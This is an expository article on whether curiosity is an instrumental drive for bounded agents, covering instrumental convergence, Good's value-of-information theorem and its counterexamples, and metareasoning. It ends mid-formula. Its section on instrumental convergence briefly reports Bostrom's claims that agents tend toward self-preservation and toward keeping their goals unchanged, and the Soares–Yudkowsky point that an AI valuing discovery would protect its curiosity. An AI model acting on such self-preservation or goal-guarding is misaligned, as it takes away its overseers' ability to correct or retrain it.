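# Curiosity and compression progress as instrumental drives in bounded agents

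## What does it mean to say that curiosity is instrumental?

Curiosity is the tendency to seek out information about things that are new, puzzling or uncertain. People and many animals have it, and in people it usually comes with a feeling of wanting to know. Engineers have built counterparts of curiosity into learning programs to get them to try actions they would otherwise leave alone. Philosophers and decision theorists have argued that almost any agent has reason to seek information, whatever its goals, because knowing more usually helps in reaching them. On this second view, curiosity is instrumental, meaning that it is worth having because it helps an agent reach its other goals.

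In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, from a thermostat to a company. A standard example is the delivery robot in *Prototypical Applications*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence (2023). The robot carries parcels, drinks and dishes between offices and laboratories. It can push doors but not pull them, needs keys for some rooms, and could fall down a staircase. Suppose the robot has just arrived in a building for which it has no map.

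### Goals, means and limits

A terminal goal, which many philosophers call a "final goal", is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else it values. Suppose the robot's only terminal goal is to get parcels to the right people soon. A charged battery and a map of the building are then instrumental goals. One way to tell the two kinds of goal apart is to see whether the agent still pursues the goal once it is no longer useful. The day before the building was demolished, a robot that valued maps only instrumentally would stop exploring, while one that valued them terminally would continue. A goal can also be both. Most people value being alive for its own sake and also need to be alive to do anything else.

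The robot is a bounded agent, meaning that its time, memory, computing power, senses or lifespan limit what it can work out or learn. Every real agent is bounded. The classical ideal is an agent that at each instant takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. A chess program that is certain to find the right move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose bounded optimality instead, which defines the best program as one that does as well as any program could on the same machine in the same environment.

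An agent may lack a fact, or it may have all the facts it needs but not have worked out what follows from them. It can gain by looking in the first case and by thinking in the second. Even the classical ideal agent can lack facts, since it weighs outcomes by its own beliefs and doesn't have to be omniscient. It cannot deduce what is behind a closed door, however well it reasons, so it has to go and look. A robot with a complete map of a thousand rooms has every fact it needs to plan the best round trip, but finding that trip could take longer than the working day.

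### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step, the environment is in some state (for example, a robot is at a certain junction with two parcels on board). The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward over time.

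Later rewards usually count for less. *Bayesian Flow Networks for Offline Trajectory Planning* (2026) gives the standard sum, which written out is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future matters.

Suppose a delivery earns the robot a reward of 1, discounted by a factor γ of 0.95 per minute. The robot knows a ten-minute route, so a delivery by that route is worth 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Near the start, it passes a door it has never opened. With probability one in ten, the door leads to a shortcut that reduces the trip to four minutes and makes the delivery worth 0.81. Otherwise the door opens onto a cupboard, the robot loses two minutes, and the delivery is worth 0.54. Trying the door therefore gives an average value of 0.57, so a robot with only one parcel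 to deliver should leave it shut. But the robot can use a shortcut it finds on every later delivery. If discounting restarts with each delivery, trying the door adds about 0.02 on average to each later trip, and by the third delivery these expected gains exceed the initial expected loss of 0.03.

This is the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes it as a choice between actions that the agent knows will yield high rewards and actions that may not, but that will provide information about future gains. In the example, the answer depended on how many parcels were left, not on any liking for unopened doors.

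An agent can explore without doing this sum. Under the ε-greedy rule, it usually takes the best action it knows but picks one at random on a small fraction of steps, such as a tenth. Boltzmann exploration gives every action some chance and favours those with higher expected reward, and a "temperature" setting controls how evenly the chances are spread. Another method adds an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates itself, to the task reward. *Merits of Curiosity*, a simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), compares intrinsic rewards including novelty, a bonus that is larger for places the agent has visited less often. With this bonus, the parcel robot may open the strange door without estimating what a shortcut would be worth. A mechanism like this, which favours learning directly, whatever the knowledge is for, is a curiosity drive. The best-known formal version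 rewards compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves in describing its past observations when its model of them improves.

### Instrumental convergence

The argument for opening the door hardly depended on the parcels. A cleaning robot, or one sent to sabotage the lifts, would have much the same use for a map. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this observation its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) holds that some instrumental values are "convergent in the sense that their attainment would increase the chances" that an agent achieves its goal, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

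Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping one's terminal goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He discusses information under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning improves an agent's decisions, and Bostrom argues that, for similar reasons, agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means. Other lists overlap with Bostrom's. Stephen Omohundro had argued earlier, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives a shorter list that begins with self-improvement and has no separate entry for information.

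Omohundro's word "drive" can mislead. He meant a tendency that will be present unless someone counteracts it, so he was predicting behaviour, not specifying the mechanism behind it. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests a psychological urge, and observes that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one is a fairly convergent instrumental goal. A curiosity drive in the sense of the novelty bonus is narrower than an Omohundro drive because it is a particular mechanism, and an agent may seek a great deal of information without it.

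Bostrom also acknowledges limits to the thesis. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need of its own knowledge. Learning takes time and effort, and storing knowledge takes memory, so an agent may do better with less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. Some agents might have a terminal goal of not knowing certain facts. Even Good's theorem, the result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, holds only under idealised conditions. So "a wide range" does not mean "all", and "many kinds of information" does not include facts that will never affect any of the agent's choices.

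### Soares's distinction

Information is useful for nearly every goal, but Nate Soares argues that a capable AI could seek it without being curious or sharing the human love of discovery. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and made the argument in a 2023 post, *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. He thought the point was obvious to his close colleagues, but he kept meeting economists, longevity researchers and technologists who missed it. In his account, people conflate three things: curiosity as something they value for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave them, and the behaviours that help in figuring out the world.

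Soares accepts that an AI that achieves difficult things will probably have to notice what surprises it and keep its attention there until it has an explanation. It doesn't follow that the AI will have the human drive of curiosity, let alone that it will value discovery as an end. The same reasoning applies to survival. In Stuart Russell's phrase, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so an AI fetching coffee has a reason to avoid trucks. People avoid trucks partly out of fear, but a machine could do so by working out that being hit would stop it from delivering the coffee and rejecting plans that lead there.

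The argument is logically hard to fault. A single possible agent that shows the behaviour without holding the value is enough to prove that the behaviour does not entail the value, and a parcel robot that opens doors strictly according to the sum above is such an agent. People do the same when they read a tedious manual to get the heating to work. How often real training produces such agents is a separate question. Soares suspects that the step from useful behaviour to terminal value is factually wrong as well as invalid, but the post offers little evidence for this.

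Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky later went further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They address the strongest argument for a curiosity instinct, that knowledge often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could have estimated beforehand. For example, someone might dig up an odd-looking patch of ground for no good reason and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the instinct is itself a set of rules of thumb about what is usually worth investigating. A mind could adopt such rules deliberately, such as always investigating strange squawking in the bathroom, or investigating discoloured soil when doing so takes little effort. It could then revise the rules as results came in, much faster than evolution revises instincts. They think this kind of calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence,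 partly because it would never waste time on useless puzzle games. An AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with the calculation.

An agent has reason to replace its curiosity with something more efficient if curiosity is only a tool. But if the agent has come to value discovery terminally, it has reason to protect its curiosity, because Bostrom's second convergent goal is to keep one's terminal goals unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They expect any such instincts to look unlike human curiosity.

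### How does a mind get there?

In the most important reply under Soares's post, the commenter accepts that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks, "how do you get there?" The commenter expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives unless their makers go to some trouble to leave them out, because a drive adds to the reward signal and lets a system improve its models and abilities by playing on its own. The parcel robot example supports this. Its calculation required a probability that the door hid a shortcut and an estimate of the minutes saved. A new robot has neither, and it may wander for days before it delivers a parcel and receives any task reward. A novelty bonus gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Both positions can be right, because Soares is discussing what a finished mind needs and the commenter is discussing how a mind develops.

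Even so, a drive is only one way of getting through that early stage. The writer Gwern Branwen describes several others in a comment on the post, also published separately as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Animals have to learn from one body's experience within one lifetime, but artificial agents can copy what they have learned into the next machine, pool experience across a fleet, practise in simulation, or study the enormous record of what humans have already tried. Simple random exploration works surprisingly well for agents with that much experience to draw on. A fleet could even explore using robots that do not look curious at all. Each robot would act on one guess about the building until it succeeded or crashed, and the shared model would learn from the result.

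Gwern also lists the conditions that must hold for curiosity to be useful. The environment must be unpredictable but still partly learnable. The agent must be able to turn what it learns into reward, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the time and effort spent learning. A short lifespan or poor memory therefore makes curiosity less useful. For example, a robot whose memory resets every night has little reason to look for shortcuts in the late afternoon. Tighter limits do not always make exploration more valuable, so anyone arguing that agents are curious because they are limited has to specify which limits they mean.

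### Three claims

"Resource limits make agents curious" can therefore mean at least three things:

- **The behaviour claim.** Limits on what agents know and can work out lead them to seek information, for a wide range of terminal goals.
- **The drive claim.** Those limits make a curiosity drive worth having, because an agent with one does better than it would by relying on calculation or chance.
- **The value claim.** Agents with curiosity drives come to have terminal curiosity: they value knowledge or learning for its own sake.

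Each claim needs its own evidence. Mathematics can support part of the claim about behaviour, and observing agents can test the rest. But a robot that calculates, a robot with a novelty bonus and a robot that values maps for their own sake may all open the same door, so watching them open it cannot establish either of the other two claims.

Testing the claim that curiosity is an instrumental drive requires comparing how well agents perform the task with and without it. A single success would be weak evidence. Gruaz and colleagues tested six intrinsic rewards in many artificial environments and found that their relative merits depended heavily on how the environment was built and on what counted as success.

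Evidence for the value claim is the hardest to get, because it has to come from cases where learning has stopped being useful. Gruaz and colleagues cite suggestive experiments in which human adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards. These results show that curiosity can override other needs in species that evolved under particular constraints. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be the parcel robot on the eve of demolition, with its novelty bonus switched off. If it kept opening doors, that would be evidence for terminal curiosity, although a habit left over from training would look much the same.

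## Is information worth having whatever the goal?

The mathematics behind the behaviour claim is best known from the statistician I. J. Good's note *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never loses on average by looking at free evidence before it chooses, roughly because it could always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway.

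Suppose the parcel robot has a delivery for a woman who may be out. Leaving the parcel at reception is worth 5 for certain. Taking it up to her office is worth 10 if she is in and nothing if she is out, and the robot puts the chance that she is in at 0.4. Going up is therefore worth 4 on average, so without more information the robot does best to use reception. Suppose it can first ring her office, and that she always answers when she is there. Going up if she answers and using reception if she doesn't is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 on average. The call raises the robot's expected utility from 5 to 7, so the value of the information is 2.

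### Good's proof

The same reasoning works for any set of actions and any observation. Let P(s) be the probability the agent gives to state s of the world, and U(a, s) the utility of taking action a in that state. An agent that chooses at once takes the action with the highest expected utility, which gives it

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Suppose it makes a free observation first, and let e stand for a possible result. After seeing e, it replaces P(s) with the conditional probability P(s|e), a step that Bayesians call conditionalising, and takes whichever action is now best. Before looking, it doesn't know which result it will see, so it weights each one by its probability:

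V₁ = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s|e) U(a, s)

Now let a* be the action the agent would have taken without looking. That action is still available after every result, so the best action after e is at least as good as a* by the new probabilities. Averaging over the results gives

V₁ ≥ Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s|e) U(a*, s) = Σₛ P(s) U(a*, s) = V₀

The first equality holds because the new probabilities, averaged over everything the agent might see, equal the old ones. V₁ is strictly greater than V₀ if there is some chance of a result that makes a* no longer the best action. Bradley and Steele (2016) put this more briefly in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, where they say that an agent that looks gets the average of the maximums, which is never less than the maximum of the averages it would get without looking.

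Others proved this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes a similar proof in a two-page note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930. Brian Skyrms found the note in the Ramsey archives in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version of the proof in 1931, after a year in Cambridge.

Hosiasson gave two arguments. One assumes that the agent's probabilities match how often things happen, and shows that over a series of bets more evidence never reduces its actual gains. The other drops that assumption and shows only that more evidence never reduces the gains the agent expects by its own probabilities. Good's proof gives this weaker guarantee, since P is whatever the agent believes. The difference matters for an agent with a poor model of the world. If the robot is wrong about who answers the phone, it may expect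 a benefit from ringing that never comes.

Even with accurate probabilities, true evidence can lead to a worse result in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they would stay in. If they learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go. If it is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in. The theorem guarantees only that such losses never outweigh the gains from the other cases when both are weighted by probability.

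### Which information is worth paying for

The proof makes no assumption about what U rewards, so it applies to an agent that delivers parcels and to one that sabotages lifts. But information that is never harmful can still be useless, and the goal determines which information is useful. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot wants a signature from reception so badly that leaving the parcel there is worth 12. Reception is the better choice even when the woman is in her office, so the call is worth nothing. The table gives the value of the same call for six robots that differ only in how much they value leaving the parcel at reception.

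| Value of reception | Best without the call | Best with the call | Value of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The call is worth most to the robot that values the two options equally beforehand. A robot with a strong preference needs a more surprising answer to make it switch options, and no answer would make the robots in the top and bottom rows switch.

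Information can also be unreliable. Suppose the robot that values reception at 5 can't ring the woman but can ask a colleague, who is right 80 per cent of the time. If he says she is in, the probability rises from 0.4 to about 0.73, and going up is worth about 7.3. If he says she is out, the robot uses reception. Asking him raises the robot's expected utility from 5 to 6, so his answer is worth 1. If he were right only 60 per cent of the time, his answer would be worth nothing, because hearing that she is in would raise the probability only to 0.5, making going up worth 5, the same as reception.

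Whatever the robot wants, the reliable call is worth at least as much as either colleague's report, because anyone with the call's result could produce a report of the same quality by sometimes giving the wrong answer on purpose. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) generalizes this into an ordering, in which one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. Extra detail also never makes evidence less valuable if the cost stays the same. In Pettigrew's example, learning the temperatures in both Baltimore and Boston is worth at least as much as learning Baltimore's alone.

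Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank most pairs of information sources. For example, knowing whether the woman is in is not a noisy version of knowing whether the lift works, or vice versa, so which is worth more depends on the robot's goal. So some information is preferable to other information whatever the goal, but no ranking of all information holds for every goal.

An agent may not yet know which decision it will face. A robot that is equally likely to value reception at 5 or at 12 would expect the call to be worth 1, the average of 2 and 0. This gives the agent a reason to learn things before it has a definite use for them, even if it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds under this kind of uncertainty, provided that the agent also learns from the choice it is offered. This condition matters because an offer can be evidence. For example,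 someone who offers a generous price for an old painting may know something about it.

Good's theorem therefore supports only part of the usual claim that information is a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists information among the things that clearly increase an agent's power to achieve its goals. The theorem implies that an expected-utility maximiser can accept any free information, whatever its goals. It has a reason to seek information only if the information might change what it does. The robot that values reception at 12 can ring or not ring, and the theorem doesn't predict which it will do.

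### Costs and mistakes

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Good's algebra is sound, so any counterexample must violate one of his assumptions. Bounded agents regularly violate two of them: that gathering information takes no resources, and that the agent will use the information correctly.

The simplest and most common exception is information that takes time or other resources to get. If ringing the office uses up time worth 1, only the robots that value reception at 4 or 5 should do it, although none of the six had a reason to refuse a call that used up nothing. The agent also gives up the value of whatever else it could have done instead, which is the opportunity cost. Pettigrew keeps Good's framework and subtracts these losses, which can differ from one state of the world to another. That works as decision theory, but it weakens the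 prediction that agents with very different goals will seek the same information. The more an agent must give up for information, the fewer the goals that justify getting it, and a bounded agent uses time and computation even on information that someone hands to it.

The assumption about correct use is easier to overlook. Pettigrew describes a man whose pocket handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, he will answer "rose or teal". If it is ochre, he will answer "teal or ochre". A bet on teal wins 3 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. On average it loses a third of a unit, so the listener should refuse it. But after either answer, a listener who takes the words at face value thinks teal has an even chance, values the bet at half a unit and accepts. So a true answer always leads this listener to accept a bet he should have refused.

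A listener who also knew how the man chose his words would do better. They would infer ochre from "teal or ochre" and bet only after hearing "rose or teal", gaining a third of a unit on average. A listener who doesn't consider why they are hearing an answer loses a third of a unit on average from the same answers. An agent with little computing power is more likely to make this mistake, because modelling the source as well as the message takes more computation.

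An agent may also doubt that it will reason properly later. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalise, and that hardly anyone should be certain of that. In his main example, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. If the first toss is heads, the chance of heads on the second is two in three, which makes the small bet worth a third of a dollar and the large one worth minus $2. But Ann suspects that she might become 90 per cent confident after seeing heads and take the large bet. If the probability of this is ε, watching the first toss is worth

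⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε

to her, which is negative when ε is greater than one in seven. Not watching is worth zero, so above that threshold she should look away. Neth goes on to prove that any chance of updating wrongly, however small, makes free information harmful for some set of choices, as long as the errors have no systematic connection with which action is actually best. He notes that AI agents can malfunction too.

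Agents with doubts needn't avoid information in general. Ann should still watch if she puts the risk of overconfidence below one in seven. At a risk of one in ten, watching is worth 10 cents to her, compared with the 33 cents that Good's formula gives. She could also rule out the large bet before the toss. Overconfidence would then lead only to the small bet, which is the right one anyway, and watching would be worth 33 cents again. Odysseus, whom Bradley and Steele use to explain a related point, did much the same when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without drowning.

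Agents with little memory or computing power can often only approximate conditionalising, so they have good reason for Ann's kind of doubt. But Ann looks away because she is aware of the risk. An agent that makes the same mistakes without suspecting it will calculate that looking is worthwhile, look, and do worse. Errors in reasoning may therefore make information less useful to bounded agents without making them seek less of it.

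### Agents that do not maximise expected utility

Some agents would refuse free information even if they were certain of reasoning perfectly, because they don't rank risky options by expected utility. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. A lottery has 100 tickets, and the agent holds one without knowing its number. A safe option pays $1,000 whatever the ticket. A gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on tickets 12 to 100. Many people choose the safe option, but many prefer the gamble if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences, because in each choice those 89 tickets pay the same under both options.

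The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory allows both. An agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Squaring the probability makes the agent cautious, because it shrinks the weight of every uncertain improvement. If such an agent values each dollar equally, the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or $990.10, so it prefers the safe $1,000.

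Now someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the gamble's value rises to about $1,653 and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the gamble, and the agent would pay up to $9.90 not to know. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence. Here, if the agent holds ticket 1, the information leads it to give up $1,000 and get nothing. For an expected-utility maximiser, the possible gains always make up for this risk, but for a cautious agent they may not.

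Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows that the problem arises in more than one theory. Expected-utility maximisers satisfy the independence condition, which says that an agent who prefers lottery B to lottery A must still prefer B when a chance event might replace either one with a third lottery. An agent violates this condition if it prefers B to A but prefers a mixture containing A to the matching mixture containing B. If such an agent learns before choosing that the chance event hasn't replaced its options, it will choose B. Learning in advance therefore leaves it with the mixture containing B, which it likes less, so it declines to learn.

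Wakker considers this an argument for expected utility, since it seems odd for a rational agent to turn down free information. Others have tried to reduce the conflict. Campbell-Moore and Salow point out that an agent that sticks to its original plan would lose nothing by looking, though only because it would take the safe option regardless. Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* proves that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. In the lottery, the cautious agent would pay to avoid learning part of the truth about its ticket, but it would also pay to learn the exact number. It could then take the gamble only on tickets 2 to 11, a plan worth $1,010 by Buchak's formula.

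Limits on memory or computing power don't by themselves produce preferences like these. An agent trained to increase its average reward has no particular reason to develop them, but one built to guard against the worst case might.

Agents that have no single probability for an event can also refuse free evidence. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten marbles each, which together hold ten black and ten white marbles in unknown proportions. A coin toss picks the urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. Before the agent knows which urn the coin picked, black has a probability of exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. Once it knows, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. This widening is called dilation. An agent that judges each option by its worst expected value will then refuse the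 bet and get nothing, so it would have paid anything less than 1 to avoid learning which urn was picked.

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld described similar cases in 2008. Neth reports that the only theory they knew of that never permits paying to avoid free data was Bayesian decision theory with a single, well-behaved probability distribution. In *When Ignorance Is Bliss* (2004), Grünwald and Halpern argue that ignoring even relevant information can be the better policy for an agent with a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele attribute much of the problem to the worst-case rule. They prefer a rule that excludes an option only when another is better under every probability the agent considers possible, and they prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay for ignorance, although it may allow it. A bounded agent often has too little data to settle on one probability, so such imprecision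 may be common. But the agent is certain to refuse the evidence only if it also uses an unusually cautious rule for choosing.

### When others react

Good's proof assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to whether the agent looks, but people and other agents do. Suppose a dealer owns a sealed crate whose contents are equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to the dealer, and are worth 2 more than that to a buyer. If neither has looked inside, the crate is worth 5 on average to the dealer and 7 to the buyer, so they can agree on a price of 6.

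Now suppose the buyer sees the dealer look. A dealer who found something worth 10 would refuse to sell for 7, so an offer of 7 or less would attract only dealers with worthless crates. The buyer works this out and will pay no more than 2. If the contents are good, the dealer keeps something worth 10. If not, the two settle on a price of about 1. The dealer now expects 5.5, half a unit less than before looking. Ignoring what was in the crate wouldn't help, since the buyer can't know that the dealer will ignore it.

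A defender of Good can reply that this information was not free. In Neth's statement of the theorem, information is free only if the agent has the same actions available before and after learning, with the same utilities, and here looking removes the option of selling at 6. This reply saves the theorem but makes it harder to apply wherever agents deal with one another. The exception also depends less on the agent's own limits than on whether others know it has looked. If the dealer could look without the buyer finding out, the price would stay at 6, and the dealer would sell only when the crate was worthless. The dealer would then average 8, which is 2 more than without looking, whereas looking in front of the buyer loses 0.5.

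## What changes when time, memory and computing power are limited?

Good's theorem applies when gathering and using evidence takes none of an agent's resources, which is rarely true for a bounded agent. A bounded agent's limits leave it more to learn, because it can't see or work out everything, but they also reduce how much it can learn and how often it can use what it learns. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers, so it helps to start with a case small enough to calculate.

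### When a trial pays for itself

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives a reward of 0.6. The other also gives a fixed reward, but the agent has never tried it and thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A single trial reveals the value. The expected reward from the trial is 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the known option gives. But there is a 40% chance that the new option is better, by 0.2 on average, in which case the agent can switch to it. The trial therefore raises the expected reward of each later choice by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

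Trying the new option loses 0.02 overall if the agent can use the result only once later, but gains 0.06 if it can use it twice. So the trial is worth making only if the agent will face the choice at least twice more and still remember the result.

Now suppose the agent will face the choice indefinitely, but has a chance p of forgetting the result between one use and the next. The result then lasts for (1 − p)/p later uses on average. The trial is worthwhile if that is more than 1.25, so p must be below 4/9. If p is 0.1, a result lasts nine uses on average and gains the agent 0.72, compared with the 0.1 it gives up to run the trial. Once the agent forgets, it is back where it started and should try the option again. An agent with a slightly unreliable memory therefore explores more often than one with a perfect memory, which needs only one trial, but an agent whose p is above 4/9 shouldn't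 explore at all.

### The value of thinking

The agent could also investigate the new option by thinking about it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out the theory of when this is worthwhile around 1991, under the name of rational metareasoning. In their definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues in the best way, minus the cost of all that thinking. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop and act. If the agent can perform only one computation c before acting, the value is

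VOC(c) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

where b is what the agent believes now, b′ is what it will believe afterwards, and E is the average over the results it might get. This is the value of information from the previous section with a thought in place of an observation. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson and Good proposed it independently. Good wanted to use it to control a chess program's search.

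Hay and colleagues analyse a case close to the one above. The agent knows what one option is worth, while the other succeeds at an unknown rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can run simulations that succeed or fail at the true rate. Suppose the known option is worth 0.6. One simulated success raises the agent's estimate of the other option from a half to two thirds, and one failure lowers it to a third. The agent therefore has a one in two chance of switching, for an expected gain of 0.067, so the first simulation is worth about 0.033 before accounting for the computing time it uses.

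Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility deducted for each computation. Here perfect information is worth 0.08, so with a deduction of 0.001 per simulation, the average is at most 80. For this particular problem, they also prove a limit on any single run, which is 237 simulations with the same deduction. If the deduction were 0.1, the agent should run none. An agent on a slower machine may therefore be right to compute less, even though it has worked out fewer of the consequences of what it knows.

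A series of simulations can still use more computing time than the decision justifies. Suppose the known option is worth a half and the other is worth either a third or two thirds, with even odds. If each simulation takes little enough computing time, the best policy runs another whenever the evidence is balanced, and there is always some chance that the next two results will cancel out and leave it balanced again. The policy is certain to stop eventually, but there is no upper limit on how many simulations it might run first.

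An agent can also think about options that would be too slow or dangerous to try. A robot that tries a bad route loses time on it, but simulating a bad route usually takes no longer than simulating a good one. The robot can also simulate driving down a staircase without damaging itself. Hay and colleagues argue that rules for real trials are therefore a poor guide to thinking. An agent following such rules tends to avoid options that look bad, and the rules don't specify when to stop.

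### Why the exact sum is out of reach

To work out the exact value of a computation, an agent must consider its possible results, what it would think about after each result, and so on. Russell and Subramanian observe that this problem is often harder than the original decision. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) recounts that Russell and Wefald themselves recognised that an optimal solution is intractable. Calculating whether the calculation is worthwhile raises the same difficulty again. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) points out that any resources an agent uses to plan its thinking are no longer available for solving the problem.

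Agents therefore need shortcuts. The simplest is to look one computation ahead, but agents that do this often stop computing too soon. Suppose the known option is worth 0.7. A single simulated success raises the estimate of the other option only to 0.67, which can't change the agent's choice, so the one-step rule runs no simulations. Two successes would raise the estimate to 0.75. This happens one time in three, so planning for up to two simulations raises the expected payoff by about 0.017, which outweighs a penalty of 0.005 per simulation.

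Hay and colleagues tested a better shortcut in a program that plays Go. The program made a rough estimate of the value of further simulation, stopped when the estimate fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small 9 × 9 board, with a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 per cent of its games against the standard version. The advantage was largest for medium budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were very few simulations, and saving them helped little when there were very many.

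Recent papers apply the same reasoning to systems built on language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses the value of computation to decide how much a model should reason before it answers. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) takes a similar view of agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents can reason, call tools, gather evidence or check results, but each action takes time, so doing more of them is not an objective in itself.

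Another shortcut is to do some of the reasoning in advance and store the results as fast reflexes, as Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) describe in *Computational rationality*. One such reflex could be to investigate anything surprising, which would be a curiosity drive. This argument for curiosity differs from Good's because it depends on how much computation it takes to calculate what knowledge is worth. It therefore bears on the drive claim, but it would fail for any agent that could get a rough estimate with little computation, as the Go program did.

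### Ignoring most of what there is to know

A bounded agent may be right to ignore evidence even when it is readily available. The economist Christopher Sims developed a theory of this called rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), an agent's observations can affect its actions only through a channel of limited capacity, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The agent has to choose which facts to let through and how accurately.

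For example, suppose a parcel is equally likely to belong on the left or the right shelf, and the agent earns 1 for choosing the correct shelf and nothing for the wrong one. If it ignores the label, it is right half the time. With one bit of attention to the label it is always right, and with half a bit it can still be right 89 per cent of the time, so the first half bit improves accuracy more than the second. An agent with one bit to use on two such parcels should therefore split it evenly between them, which earns 1.78 on average, compared with 1.5 for reading one label perfectly and guessing the other.

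*Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) shows that when gathering information takes resources, the best way of gathering it leads to random choices, including some mistakes. Under fairly simple assumptions, these choices follow the logit formula that economists use to model household choices, which has the same exponential form as Boltzmann exploration. So an agent that sometimes takes the worse option might be exploring, or it might not have looked closely at its options.

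Sims's agent divides its attention among facts that bear on a decision it already faces. An agent that learns over time also has to choose what to become good at. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, start from the premise that a complex environment contains too much to learn in any reasonable time. Even finding the best action may take too long, so their agent picks an easier target. At each step it looks for the target action Ã that minimises

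I(ℰ; Ã) + β E[(r(A*) − r(Ã))²]

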